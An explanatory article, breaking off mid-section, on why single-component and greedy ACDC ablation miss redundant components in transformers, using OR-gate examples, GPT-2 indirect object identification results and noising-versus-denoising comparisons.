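# Redundant components that single and greedy ablation miss in neural networks

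## How ablation experiments measure what a component does

Ablation is a standard way to find out what a part of a neural network does. A researcher removes the part, runs the network again and measures how much worse it performs. This method can miss what a part does when another part does the same job, because removing either one leaves the other working and performance barely drops.

Most research on this problem belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Researchers in this field mostly study transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and much of what they know about redundancy comes from one small task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named it indirect object identification (IOI) in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released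 in 2019, prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". A simple rule for finding the right continuation, "Mary", is to collect the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one left.

The model outputs a score, called a logit, for every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns these scores into probabilities. The usual measure for IOI is the logit margin, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found an average margin of 3.56, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A margin of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, since other words can also follow "gave a drink to". The margin leaves out those other words and compares only the two names.

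### Components, edges and the residual stream

A transformer is easiest to take apart if one pictures it as a set of components around a shared channel. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out this view. The channel is the residual stream, a vector of numbers for each token in the prompt. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. Every component reads from the stream and adds its output back to it. If $x$ is the stream that enters an attention layer with twelve heads, the stream that leaves is

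$$x + h_1(x) + h_2(x) + \dots + h_{12}(x).$$

GPT-2 small has twelve layers of twelve heads, so 144 heads and 12 MLP layers.

Components add to the residual stream rather than replace it, so what a head writes in layer 2 is still there in layer 9 unless something in between cancels it. A late component can therefore read an early one's output directly. The model can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are components, with an edge from each component to every later one that can read its output. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small.

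The sum also explains why the margin is a convenient measure. The last step from stream to logits is linear, apart from a rescaling, so each component adds its own amount to the margin. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, imagine a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name. It contributes 1 to the margin whatever the other components are doing, but its effect on the probability of "Mary" varies. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. This matters a lot for redundancy, which shows up as effects that don't add. A nonlinear measure such as probability would make some effects fail to add even without redundancy.

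Researchers can ablate either a component or a single edge between two components. Suppose head A writes a vector $a$ into the stream, and heads B and C both read the stream later. Ablating A replaces $a$ with another vector $a'$ for everything that reads the stream after A. Ablating the edge from A to B makes this replacement only in B's input, so C and the final output still receive $a$.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two possible networks that we can tell apart by cutting a single edge but not by ablating a whole component. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A writes to the output directly, and B reads A and boosts the signal. Ablating either A or B does damage in both networks, but cutting the direct edge from A to the output does damage only in the second.

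### What goes in the gap

Oskin (2026) points out in *Through the Looking Glass* that a transformer has no built-in "off" value for a component. An experimenter therefore has to replace the component's output with something else. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, mean ablation with the component's average output over some set of inputs, and resample ablation with the component's output on one other input.

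Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as a constant offset. Mean ablation keeps that average and removes what varies between prompts, such as which name a head is copying. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling because more interpretability projects have used it. They also cite an argument by Lawrence Chan and others that zeros and averages both take the network too far from states it can actually reach.

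In one model, removal results were fairly robust to the choice of replacement value, but results from keeping only selected pieces were not. Oskin worked with a model of GPT-2 small's design and with pieces much smaller than attention heads. When he removed the pieces he had identified as responsible for a prediction, the prediction changed in 81% of cases with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampled values. When he instead kept those pieces and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. Zeros inflate the keep-only result because much of the model's internal output works against the predicted token, and zeroing the rest of the network removes that opposition too.

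### The normal run and the corrupted run

Resampling needs a second input, which researchers usually make by corrupting the first. For IOI, Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, giving prompts like "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name repeats, so there is no right answer. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) changed only the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer.

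The choice of corruption limits what an experiment can find. A component that produces the same output on the original and corrupted prompts will show no effect, however much the model depends on it. After Zhang and Nanda's swap, the prompt still contains a repeated name, so the experiment misses a component that detects only repetition. A corrupted prompt with three unrelated names has no repetition, so the experiment can find that component. Zhang and Nanda also tried adding random noise to the representation of the second "John", and found a different set of heads. They recommend swaps over noise because noise seems to disrupt the model's normal workings.

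A researcher can run a model on two prompts and copy activations (the values that components produce during a run) from either run into the other. Copying in either direction is called activation patching.

- Noising starts from the normal run. The researcher first runs the corrupted prompt and saves the activations, then runs the normal prompt while overwriting the chosen components with the saved values, and looks for what breaks the behaviour.
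- Denoising starts from the corrupted run. The researcher saves activations from the normal prompt, runs the corrupted prompt while restoring the chosen components to their normal values, and looks for what brings the behaviour back.

Either way, everything downstream of the patch recomputes from the altered stream. Later components can therefore change their outputs, and a backup, if there is one, can compensate for the ablated component.

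Zhang and Nanda put the result on a common scale:

$$\frac{\text{patched margin} - \text{corrupted margin}}{\text{normal margin} - \text{corrupted margin}}$$

Suppose the margin is 3 on the normal prompt and −3 after the swap, and restoring one head raises it to 0. That head scores 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

Noising and denoising detect different kinds of redundancy. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that most methods for finding the components behind a behaviour rely on noising.

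The other common measure of damage is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares the model's whole output before and after an intervention. If $P(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ in the intact model and $Q(t)$ its probability in the altered one, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree on every token and grows as they part.

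The margin and KL divergence have different weaknesses. GPT-2 small contains heads that lower the right name's logit, and removing them raises the margin, so a search for components that keep the margin high will discard them. KL divergence penalises a change in either direction, which is one reason to use it, though Conmy and colleagues still recovered these heads only at very strict settings. However, KL divergence also counts changes among words unrelated to the task. The margin can also be misleading in denoising, because the corrupted model may strongly favour the wrong name. A patch that only damages the model can then lower that name's logit and look like a partial repair. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures, and they trust the margin most when the measures disagree.

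### Circuits, faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is a subset of the graph's components or edges that a researcher proposes as the explanation of one behaviour. To run a circuit alone, researchers ablate everything outside it. For IOI, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads, and they left the MLP layers untouched when they ran it alone.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. The circuit reached 87% of the full model's margin, but that figure depends on the ablation method, which was mean ablation of whole heads at specific token positions. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that resample ablation gave systematically lower scores than mean ablation, and that ablating edges at specific positions gave a median score well above 100%.

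Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a similar gap in a copying task on Pythia models. An automated search had selected individual edges. Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of the components where those edges start, including many that the search did not select. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A faithfulness percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which parts of the model the researchers left active.

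A circuit is complete if it contains every component that matters. Wang and colleagues introduced this criterion because a faithful circuit can still be missing some of those components. They proposed that a complete circuit should respond as the full model does when the same components are removed from both. For example, if a model has two interchangeable pathways, a circuit that includes only one of them is faithful, since one pathway is enough. But removing that pathway from both leaves the circuit with no working pathway, while the model can still use the other.

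GPT-2 small comes close to this on IOI. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the main writers of the right name. On their prompts, this changed the margin by only 0.28 from its starting value of 2.57.

### Why researchers remove one component at a time

The obvious remedy is to remove components in combination, but the compute required is an obstacle. Each intervention needs its own forward pass, which is one complete run of the model on a prompt. Ablating $k$ components one at a time on $n$ prompts therefore takes on the order of $nk$ passes, according to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025). For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that is 144 ablated runs per prompt, which takes little compute.

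The compute needed to test combinations grows quickly, since the same 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and more than $10^{43}$ subsets. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied models with between 234 components (Gemma 2 2B) and 1,188 (Qwen3 4B), counting heads and MLP layers. Qwen3 4B has about 705,000 pairs of components.

Single ablation also rests on a reasonable assumption that a few components account for most of a behaviour. Many case studies have traced a behaviour to a small part of the network, and if that holds, ablating each component in turn should make the important ones stand out. This gives one number per component, which a researcher can plot and then follow up with more careful experiments.

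Testing components one at a time can miss important ones, even in a well-studied circuit. Zhang and Nanda restored the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time on IOI, using the name swap and the margin, and flagged only one of the three main name-writing heads. They counted a head only if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, so redundancy may not fully explain the misses. They took the misses as a sign that finding the full circuit requires manual inspection and patching of individual paths.

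Ablating units smaller than heads one at a time takes too much computation, even though the number of runs grows only linearly with the number of units. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate that a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model from DeepMind. They studied a shortcut, attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate every component's effect at once from two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. It still estimates the effect of changing one component while all the others stay as they were, so even a perfect estimate can be near zero for a component with a working duplicate.

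## Why removing one of two sufficient components shows almost nothing

Suppose two components, A and B, both feed a third component, C, and only C affects the output directly. Each of A and B is either on, with its normal value, or off, with an ablated one. The result of ablation depends on how C combines its inputs, and Chen and colleagues distinguish three ways. Under OR structure, C works if either input is on. Under AND structure, C works only if both are on. Under additive structure, which they call an ADDER gate, each input contributes a fixed amount whether or not the other is on.

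In the table, C's output ranges from 0 to 1, and each additive input contributes 0.5. Damage is how far the output falls from its value with both inputs on.

| | OR | AND | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both inputs on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with either one on | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Output with neither on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Damage from removing one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum of the two single damages | 0 | 2 | 1 |
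| Damage from removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing both inputs causes damage of 1 in all three cases. Under additive structure, the damages from removing each input alone add up to 1. Under AND structure they add up to 2, because removing either input already does the full damage. Under OR structure they add up to 0. OR structure is the extreme case of superadditive damage, where removing components together does more damage than removing each one separately does in total.

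Under OR, where either A or B is sufficient, a researcher who sees only the damage from removing each one alone would conclude that both are irrelevant. More prompts or a more precise measure would not help, because the experiment correctly measures what the model loses when A is removed and B remains, and that loss is zero.

### A single ReLU can produce OR structure

Trained networks have no built-in logic gates, but their ordinary nonlinearities can behave like them. A common one is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Conmy and colleagues give a formula that makes an OR gate out of one ReLU, with $x$ and $y$ equal to 1 when A and B are on and 0 when they are off:

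$$C(x, y) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y).$$

With both inputs on, the ReLU receives −1 and returns 0, so C is 1. With one input on, the ReLU receives 0 and returns 0, so C is still 1. With both off, it receives 1 and returns 1, so C falls to 0.

The formula also explains why gradients miss both inputs. When A and B are on, the ReLU receives −1, well inside its flat region. A small change to $x$ or $y$ leaves its output at 0, so

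$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial y} = 0.$$

Attribution patching estimates the effect of an ablation by multiplying this gradient by the change the ablation would make. The gradient is zero here, so both A and B score zero. For comparison, Chen and colleagues build an AND gate as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$. With both inputs on, this ReLU receives 1 and has a slope of 1, so the estimate for each input is 1, which matches the true damage from ablating that input alone. The gradient therefore approximates single ablation well in both gates, and under OR it misses both components just as single ablation does. Both groups confirmed this in toy transformers, which the next section covers.

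Gradients do not always underrate redundant components, though. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) studied small transformers trained on a sorting task and found a group of components with high gradient scores. Removing one of them changed accuracy by only 3.1% on average, while removing the whole group cut it by 43.8%. The accuracy loss from removing such groups varied a lot between training runs. Still, it seems that a zero gradient indicates a flat response at the current operating point, and that components can be redundant without having a zero gradient.

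### When each component does most of the job

Components in a trained network are unlikely to be exact duplicates, but the same formula also covers partial redundancy, because $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$ is $x + y$ capped at 1. Suppose A and B each send 0.8. Their total is 1.6, so C outputs 1. Removing either one lowers C's output by 0.2, while removing both lowers it by 1. The two single effects add up to 0.4, which is 0.6 less than the effect of removing both.

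More generally, if each input sends an amount $s$ between 0.5 and 1, the single damage is $1 - s$ and the part that the single tests miss is $2s - 1$. The tests miss nothing at $s = 0.5$, where the structure is additive, and everything at $s = 1$, where it is a pure OR gate. Between these two values, the gradient does worse than ablation. At $s = 0.8$, for example, the total is 1.6 and C's response is flat, so the gradient score is zero even though removing one input causes damage of 0.2.

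The cap can be gradual. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two neurons that can each raise a third neuron to roughly the level that triggers some behaviour. When both are active, they raise it only slightly more than either does alone, because its response grows logarithmically or has reached the top of an S-shaped curve. Removing either one therefore has a small effect.

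Heimersheim and Nanda are not very worried about the effect being small. They think of backup heads as leaky OR gates, and cite earlier work in which the backup made up for about 70% of the original component's contribution. The remaining 30% is usually large enough to notice. Mueller is more worried, because circuit searches typically keep a component only if its effect exceeds some cutoff, so they can discard components with small effects. In the 0.8 example, a cutoff of 0.3 would discard both A and B, although C gets its entire input from them. The small effect therefore helps only if the researcher sets a low enough cutoff, which also keeps many components that barely matter.

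The choice of measure can also make an additive structure look like an OR gate. Suppose A and B each add 3 to the logit margin and the rest of the model subtracts 2. The margin is 4 with both, 1 with only one and −2 with neither. Each removal lowers the margin by 3, so the margin shows no redundancy. But the model still answers correctly with one component and incorrectly with neither, so accuracy follows the OR column of the table. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against yes-or-no measures in exploratory work partly for this reason. Ye measured damage in accuracy, so some of the gap between 3.1% and 43.8% may come from a threshold like this one.

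Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves a related result about components that only add to the output. Copying a component's value from another prompt changes the output by the difference between its values on the two prompts, while deleting the component changes the output by its value on the current prompt. Suppose two components each write 3 on one prompt and −1 on another, and the rest of the model always contributes 0.5. The margin is 6.5 on the first prompt and −1.5 on the second. Copying one component's value from the first prompt into the second raises the margin to 2.5, which flips the model's decision. Deleting that component on the second prompt gives −0.5, which leaves the decision unchanged. Either component therefore looks decisive under copying but dispensable under deletion. Khemais notes that this looks just like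 self-repair, even though nothing in the model compensates for the deletion.

### Restoring a component reverses the pattern

Noising starts with both inputs on and removes one, while denoising starts with both corrupted and restores one. Under OR, restoring either input alone raises the output from 0 to 1. Under AND, restoring either one leaves the output at 0, because the other is still corrupted. Under additive structure, restoring one input raises the output by 0.5, and removing one lowers the output by the same amount. Both methods therefore detect additive inputs, but only noising detects AND inputs and only denoising detects OR inputs.

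Heimersheim and Nanda describe this mirror rule and say that noising tests whether a component is necessary and denoising whether it is sufficient. They illustrate the AND case with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds when both words are present. Noising flags the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, but denoising flags only the neuron, since restoring the head does nothing while "Peace" is still corrupted.

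For two inputs, a simple identity connects the two directions:

$$\underbrace{C(1,1) - C(0,1)}_{\text{damage from removing A}} + \underbrace{C(0,1) - C(0,0)}_{\text{recovery from restoring B alone}} = C(1,1) - C(0,0).$$

The right-hand side is the joint damage. If removing A causes no damage, restoring B alone must recover all of the joint damage. In the 0.8 example, removing A causes 0.2 damage and restoring B alone recovers 0.8, which add up to the joint damage of 1.

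Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a version of this for real transformers. They compare one component with everything that bypasses it, and show that its noising effect equals its denoising effect plus an interaction term. For the two-input gate, the term is

$$C(1,1) - C(1,0) - C(0,1) + C(0,0).$$

The interaction term equals −1 under OR, +1 under AND and 0 when the effects are additive. In the 0.8 example, it equals −0.6. Its negative is the joint damage minus the sum of the single damages.

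Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the denoising and noising effects of all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on IOI, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), one of the main name-writing heads, had the largest denoising effect, 2.575, but its noising effect was only 0.294, the twelfth largest.

The gap also depends on the prompts. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, noising and denoising ranked the heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.919. With three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.509. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain this with an upper bound on the interaction. The bound is the product of how far the corruption moves the component, how far it moves the rest of the model, and how sharply the later layers' response curves. A small corruption keeps the first two factors small. If the later layers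 respond linearly, the interaction is zero however large the corruption is.

Researchers often test circuit-discovery methods on small transformers that a compiler called Tracr builds from known programs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such programs, so a method could do well on most of them without having to find an OR gate.

However, a negative interaction does not prove that a component has a duplicate. Four of the heads that Wang and colleagues identified as backups behave much like the main name-writing heads, and all four have negative interactions. But ablating the main heads changed the effects of three of them by at most 0.02 each, so those three were not obviously compensating for the main heads. The interaction compares a component with the rest of the model as a whole, so it cannot show which other component, if any,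 does the same job.

Switching a component on can also expose a circuit that is faithful but incomplete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which A and B both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the model outputs A OR B. With everything outside the circuit set to zero, A alone, B alone and the two together all reproduce the model's output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A alone and B alone. But if A is set to 1 while the input is 0, the model outputs 1 and a circuit containing only B outputs 0, which rules that circuit out. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, leaving the circuit with both. These interventions are easy to find because the example has only two pathways and we know where they are. In a large network, it is hard to find interventions that separate the pathways.

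### Parallel copies and dormant backups

Philosophers ran into the same problem when trying to define causation. Mueller points out that ablation experiments rely on a counterfactual test, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973. By this test, an event depends on a cause if the event happens when the cause is present and would not have happened without it.

In the standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, each hard enough to break it. If either one had not thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so by this test the breaking depended on neither throw. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The counterpart in a network is a set of parallel copies, which are redundant components that are all active in the normal run and feed a component that needs only one of them.

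In a second version, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, so Billy's hits nothing. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. This is preemption, and its counterpart in a neural network is a dormant backup, a component that contributes little when the network runs normally and more once another component is removed. The test misses Billy's throw because it made no difference this time. It also misses Suzy's, which broke the bottle, because Billy's rock would have done so anyway.

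In a case of preemption, simple ablations miss both components if the backup fully compensates for the loss of the primary one. Mueller writes that they would find the primary component and miss only the backup, which is true if the backup makes up for only part of the loss, as in the 70% case above.

Once a primary component is known, a researcher can ablate it and see which other components start to matter. With parallel copies, no component stands out at first, and Mueller suspects that finding them may require searching over sets of components. He also recommends both ablating active components and injecting high activations into inactive ones.

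Mueller argues that the components single ablation misses may not be random, which weakens the case for accepting a few misses so that the search can finish. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablation will keep missing the same kinds, and the resulting picture of the network will be skewed.

It is less clear how often language models contain true parallel copies. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated them in a large language model, although researchers had documented backups. He expected the effects of similar components to usually add up, so that ablating any one of them would still show an effect. Chen and colleagues later sorted the edges of an IOI circuit into the three types and found that the edges they labelled OR usually connected several components with the same function to one later component. This is consistent with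 parallel copies, but the labels depend on comparing a noising circuit with a denoising circuit, and additive edges can be mislabelled OR if the two circuits differ in size.

### Why no score for single components can always find a dormant backup

Gong and colleagues prove that better measurements of each component cannot always reveal the backups without further ablation. They consider every score that depends only on three facts about a component in the intact model: its activation, the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, and the change in the output when a researcher ablates that component alone. Their proof constructs a backup and an irrelevant component for which all three facts are the same.

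Let the model's logits be

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [\,q + (1 - q)\,a\,]\,w.$$

Here $w$ is a fixed change to the logits, such as raising "Mary" relative to "John", and $z_{\text{base}}$ covers everything else. The number $q$ is 1 when the primary set (the already known components) is in place and 0 when it is removed. The backup's activation $a$ is normally 1 and becomes 0 under ablation. The irrelevant component's activation is also normally 1, but it does not appear in the formula.

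1. In the intact model, $q = 1$, so the bracket equals 1 whatever $a$ is. Ablating the backup changes nothing. Ablating the irrelevant component changes nothing either.
2. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $(1 - q)w$, which is 0 when $q = 1$. The derivative for the irrelevant component is 0 because the formula does not contain it. Both activations are 1, so all three facts agree, and any score based on them must give the two components the same value.
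3. Now remove the primary set, so that $q = 0$ and the bracket equals $a$. The backup is still on, so the output stays the same. Ablating the backup as well brings the bracket down to 0, and the model loses $w$. Ablating the irrelevant component instead still changes nothing.

The two components therefore play different roles that no such score can distinguish, but removing the primary set does distinguish them. A later section describes the scan that Gong and colleagues propose based on this idea.

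The bracket equals $q + a - qa$, an OR gate that is 1 whenever $q$ or $a$ is 1. It is symmetric in the primary set and the backup, so in this construction removing the primary set alone also has no effect.

The proof shows that these scores can fail, but not that they usually do. It assumes that a backup has no effect while the main component is intact, but real backups can have a small one. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one backup head, L10H2, had a noising effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 after they ablated the main name-writing heads. A score could in principle pick up the 0.05 effect, but an effect that small would be easy to overlook.

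The proof also covers only measurements of one component at a time. If $q$ can vary continuously, the backup's derivative changes with $q$ at rate $-w$, while the irrelevant component's derivative changes at rate 0, so a measurement on the pair would tell them apart without removing anything. This doesn't work for the ReLU gate with both inputs fully on, because small changes to the inputs, in any combination, leave its output unchanged. Only a change large enough to leave this flat region reveals that the inputs matter.

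### More than two redundant components

The argument extends directly to $k$ components that each suffice:

$$C(x_1, \dots, x_k) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - \dots - x_k).$$

The output is 1 as long as at least one of the $k$ inputs is on, so it doesn't change until all $k$ are removed. Testing pairs therefore detects redundancy between two components but not among three. GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible triples of attention heads, about 47 times the number of pairs.

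Gong and colleagues use a standard formula that splits the damage from a joint ablation into the contributions of each combination of components. If $\delta_A$ is the damage from removing the set $A$, the contribution of a set $T$ beyond that of its smaller subsets is

$$I_T = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T| - |A|}\,\delta_A.$$

For two components, this is the joint damage minus the two single damages. For $k$ components under OR, every $\delta_A$ is zero except the one for the full set, so every smaller combination contributes 0 and the full set contributes 1. Testing pairs or triples therefore gives no partial signal to guide a search towards the right group.

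In graded cases the damage starts earlier. With three inputs of 0.8 and a cap of 1, removing one leaves 1.6 and does no damage, removing two leaves 0.8 and does 0.2 of damage, and removing all three does 1. With only two inputs, removing one did 0.2 of damage, but the third copy prevents that. Many weak components can have the same effect. Ten inputs of 0.2 add up to 2, twice what C can use, so removing any five does no damage. The sixth removal does 0.2 of damage, and so does each one after it, even though all ten components are identical.

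## How greedy edge removal discards a whole pathway

When a researcher ablates the two inputs of an OR gate separately, both look useless. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm from Conmy and colleagues, still discards only one, because it permanently deletes one input before testing the other. The remaining input is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour, but the resulting circuit can be missing everything that fed the deleted one.

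### How ACDC chooses edges

A researcher gives ACDC a graph of the model, a set of normal prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt, and a threshold $\tau$. ACDC starts with the full graph $G$ and shrinks it. At any point, the edges that are left form a subgraph $H$. To run $H$, ACDC gives the model a normal prompt and overwrites every deleted edge with the value it carries on the corrupted prompt. The search goes as follows:

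1. Sort the components so that the output comes first and the earliest components come last.
2. Take the next component in this order and go through the edges that enter it, one at a time.
3. Remove one of these edges temporarily, which gives a smaller subgraph $H_{\text{new}}$, and calculate the added KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)$.
4. If the added divergence is below $\tau$, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
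5. Once every incoming edge has had its test, move on to the next component.

This search is greedy: it judges each removal by its immediate effect and never revisits the decision. It tests each edge once, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of edges. The results can be very sparse. Conmy and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should continue with a later year. One run kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

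Unlike single ablation, ACDC measures an edge's effect in the current subgraph, where thousands of edges may already be corrupted. It therefore detects when an earlier deletion has made a later edge essential, but it can't revisit the earlier deletion. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) is thus only partly right to criticise ACDC for failing to capture how edges interact.

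### From one gate to a whole pathway

This example uses the OR gate from the previous section, where A and B feed C and C feeds the output. To keep the arithmetic simple, we use the fall in C's output in place of the added KL divergence.

ACDC begins at the output and tests the edge from C. Removing it causes damage of 1, so the edge stays. ACDC then moves to C and tests the edge from A. B is still on, so the damage is 0 and ACDC deletes the edge. When it tests the edge from B, A can no longer compensate, so the damage is 1 and the edge stays. The final circuit contains B and C, and it reproduces the model's output perfectly.

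More is lost when A and B each sit at the end of a longer pathway. Chen and colleagues describe a model with two identical pathways that share no components and meet at an OR gate. In the smallest version, A1 feeds A2, B1 feeds B2, and both A2 and B2 feed C. ACDC tests the seven edges in this order:

| Edge tested | Added damage | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| C → output | 1 | keep |
| A2 → C | 0 | delete |
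| B2 → C | 1 | keep |
| A1 → A2 | 0 | delete |
| B1 → B2 | 1 | keep |
| input → A1 | 0 | delete |
| input → B1 | 1 | keep |

Removing the edge from A2 to C does no damage because B2 compensates for its loss. A2 then has no remaining route to the output, so removing the edge from A1 to A2 can't change the model's predictions. This second removal adds exactly zero divergence, so ACDC deletes the edge at any positive threshold. The same happens to every edge further upstream in the pathway, so ACDC removes the whole pathway regardless of its length.

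The cascade stops at a component that also affects the output by another route. Suppose A2 also feeds a component D, which affects the output independently of C. Removing the edge from A1 to A2 then damages the output through D, so ACDC can keep that edge. The circuit would include A2 and its link to D, but not its link to C. A researcher who inferred A2's role from this circuit would miss its effect through C.

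Starting the search at the input gives the same result as starting at the output. The search deletes the edge from the input to A1, because the B pathway is intact and removing the edge does no damage. A1 then always produces its corrupted value, so replacing its value with the corrupted one changes nothing, and the search also deletes the edges from A1 to A2 and from A2 to C. Any order leaves exactly one of the two pathways, because the first edge tested is dispensable whichever pathway it is on, and once it is gone, every edge on the other pathway is essential.

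### Visiting order decides which copy survives

The researcher chooses the order in which ACDC goes through a component's incoming edges. Conmy and colleagues normally went from later layers to earlier ones and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. With this order, if two heads in different layers are each sufficient for the component, ACDC deletes the later head's edge and keeps the earlier head's. If both heads are in the same layer, it deletes the higher-numbered head's edge.

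Layers have a real order in the model, but the heads within a layer work in parallel, so their numbering is arbitrary. Two heads could swap labels without changing the computation, yet whether a head appears in a circuit can depend on its label.

Conmy and colleagues studied a two-layer model on induction, where the model continues a sequence by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of it, as in completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". They found that going through the heads in increasing order was important for getting better results. They don't say that redundancy was the reason, and other interactions between edges can also make a greedy search depend on order.

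One remedy is to run the search several times in different orders and combine the circuits. Chen and colleagues mention varying the order as a way to find different surviving edges. For two redundant inputs, one run in each direction finds both. For $k$ inputs that each suffice, only the last one tested survives, so each run finds one of the $k$. With random orders, it takes 3 runs on average to find both of two inputs and 5.5 to find all of three. This could be practical for a small model, but the compute adds up. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours to extract 75 circuits. Combining runs would also collect edges that were included by chance, and someone would have to separate those from the redundant ones.

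### The threshold decides how many copies survive

A threshold can protect components that are only partly redundant. In the earlier example with two inputs of 0.8 and a cap of 1, deleting either edge first lowers the output by 0.2, and then deleting the other lowers it by 0.8.

- With a threshold of 0.1, ACDC keeps both edges, since the first deletion would cost too much.
- With a threshold of 0.3, it deletes whichever edge it tests first and keeps the other.
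- With a threshold of 0.9, it deletes both.

If A and B were exact duplicates, the first deletion would cost nothing, and no positive threshold would keep both.

Depending on the threshold and the order of testing, ACDC can also remove the stronger component. Suppose A sends 0.9 and B sends 0.7. Removing A alone worsens the metric by 0.3, and removing B alone worsens it by 0.1. With a threshold of 0.35, ACDC deletes whichever component it tests first and keeps the other, so if it tests A first, only the weaker B remains in the circuit.

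When there are many weak inputs, the greedy rule can delete all of them. In the earlier example with ten inputs of 0.2, no deletion lowers the output by more than 0.2, so a threshold of 0.3 allows all ten deletions and the output falls to 0. This can happen because ACDC compares each deletion with the current subgraph rather than with the intact model, so it limits the change at each step but not the total change.

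The total loss can be far larger than the threshold. Makou and colleagues chose thresholds between 0.00025 and 0.0016 for their five models. The circuits they used to choose them had KL divergences between 0.24 and 0.50, about 150 to 1,150 times the threshold. A low threshold therefore doesn't guarantee a small total loss. These results don't show that the searches deleted redundant groups, because small unrelated losses add up in the same way.

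Lowering the threshold also makes the circuit bigger. Conmy and colleagues tested this on a four-layer model that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. At a threshold of 0.095, ACDC kept 34 of the 1,377 edges in the model's graph, and the circuit's KL divergence from the model was 1.2. At 0.005, it kept 258 edges and the divergence was 0.33. L1H2, a head that earlier manual work had described as supporting but not essential, was in the larger circuit but not the smaller one. The ACDC result alone doesn't show whether L1H2 has a small effect because other heads do much the same job or because it doesn't do very much.

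### What happened in toy transformers

Conmy and colleagues demonstrated the problem with OR gates in an appendix. They built a transformer with one layer, two attention heads and a residual stream one number wide. Each head always writes 1 into the stream, and the MLP layer computes the OR of the two outputs with the ReLU formula from the previous section. They used a single prompt and zero ablation. The correct circuit has three edges, one from each head to the MLP layer and one from the MLP layer to the output.

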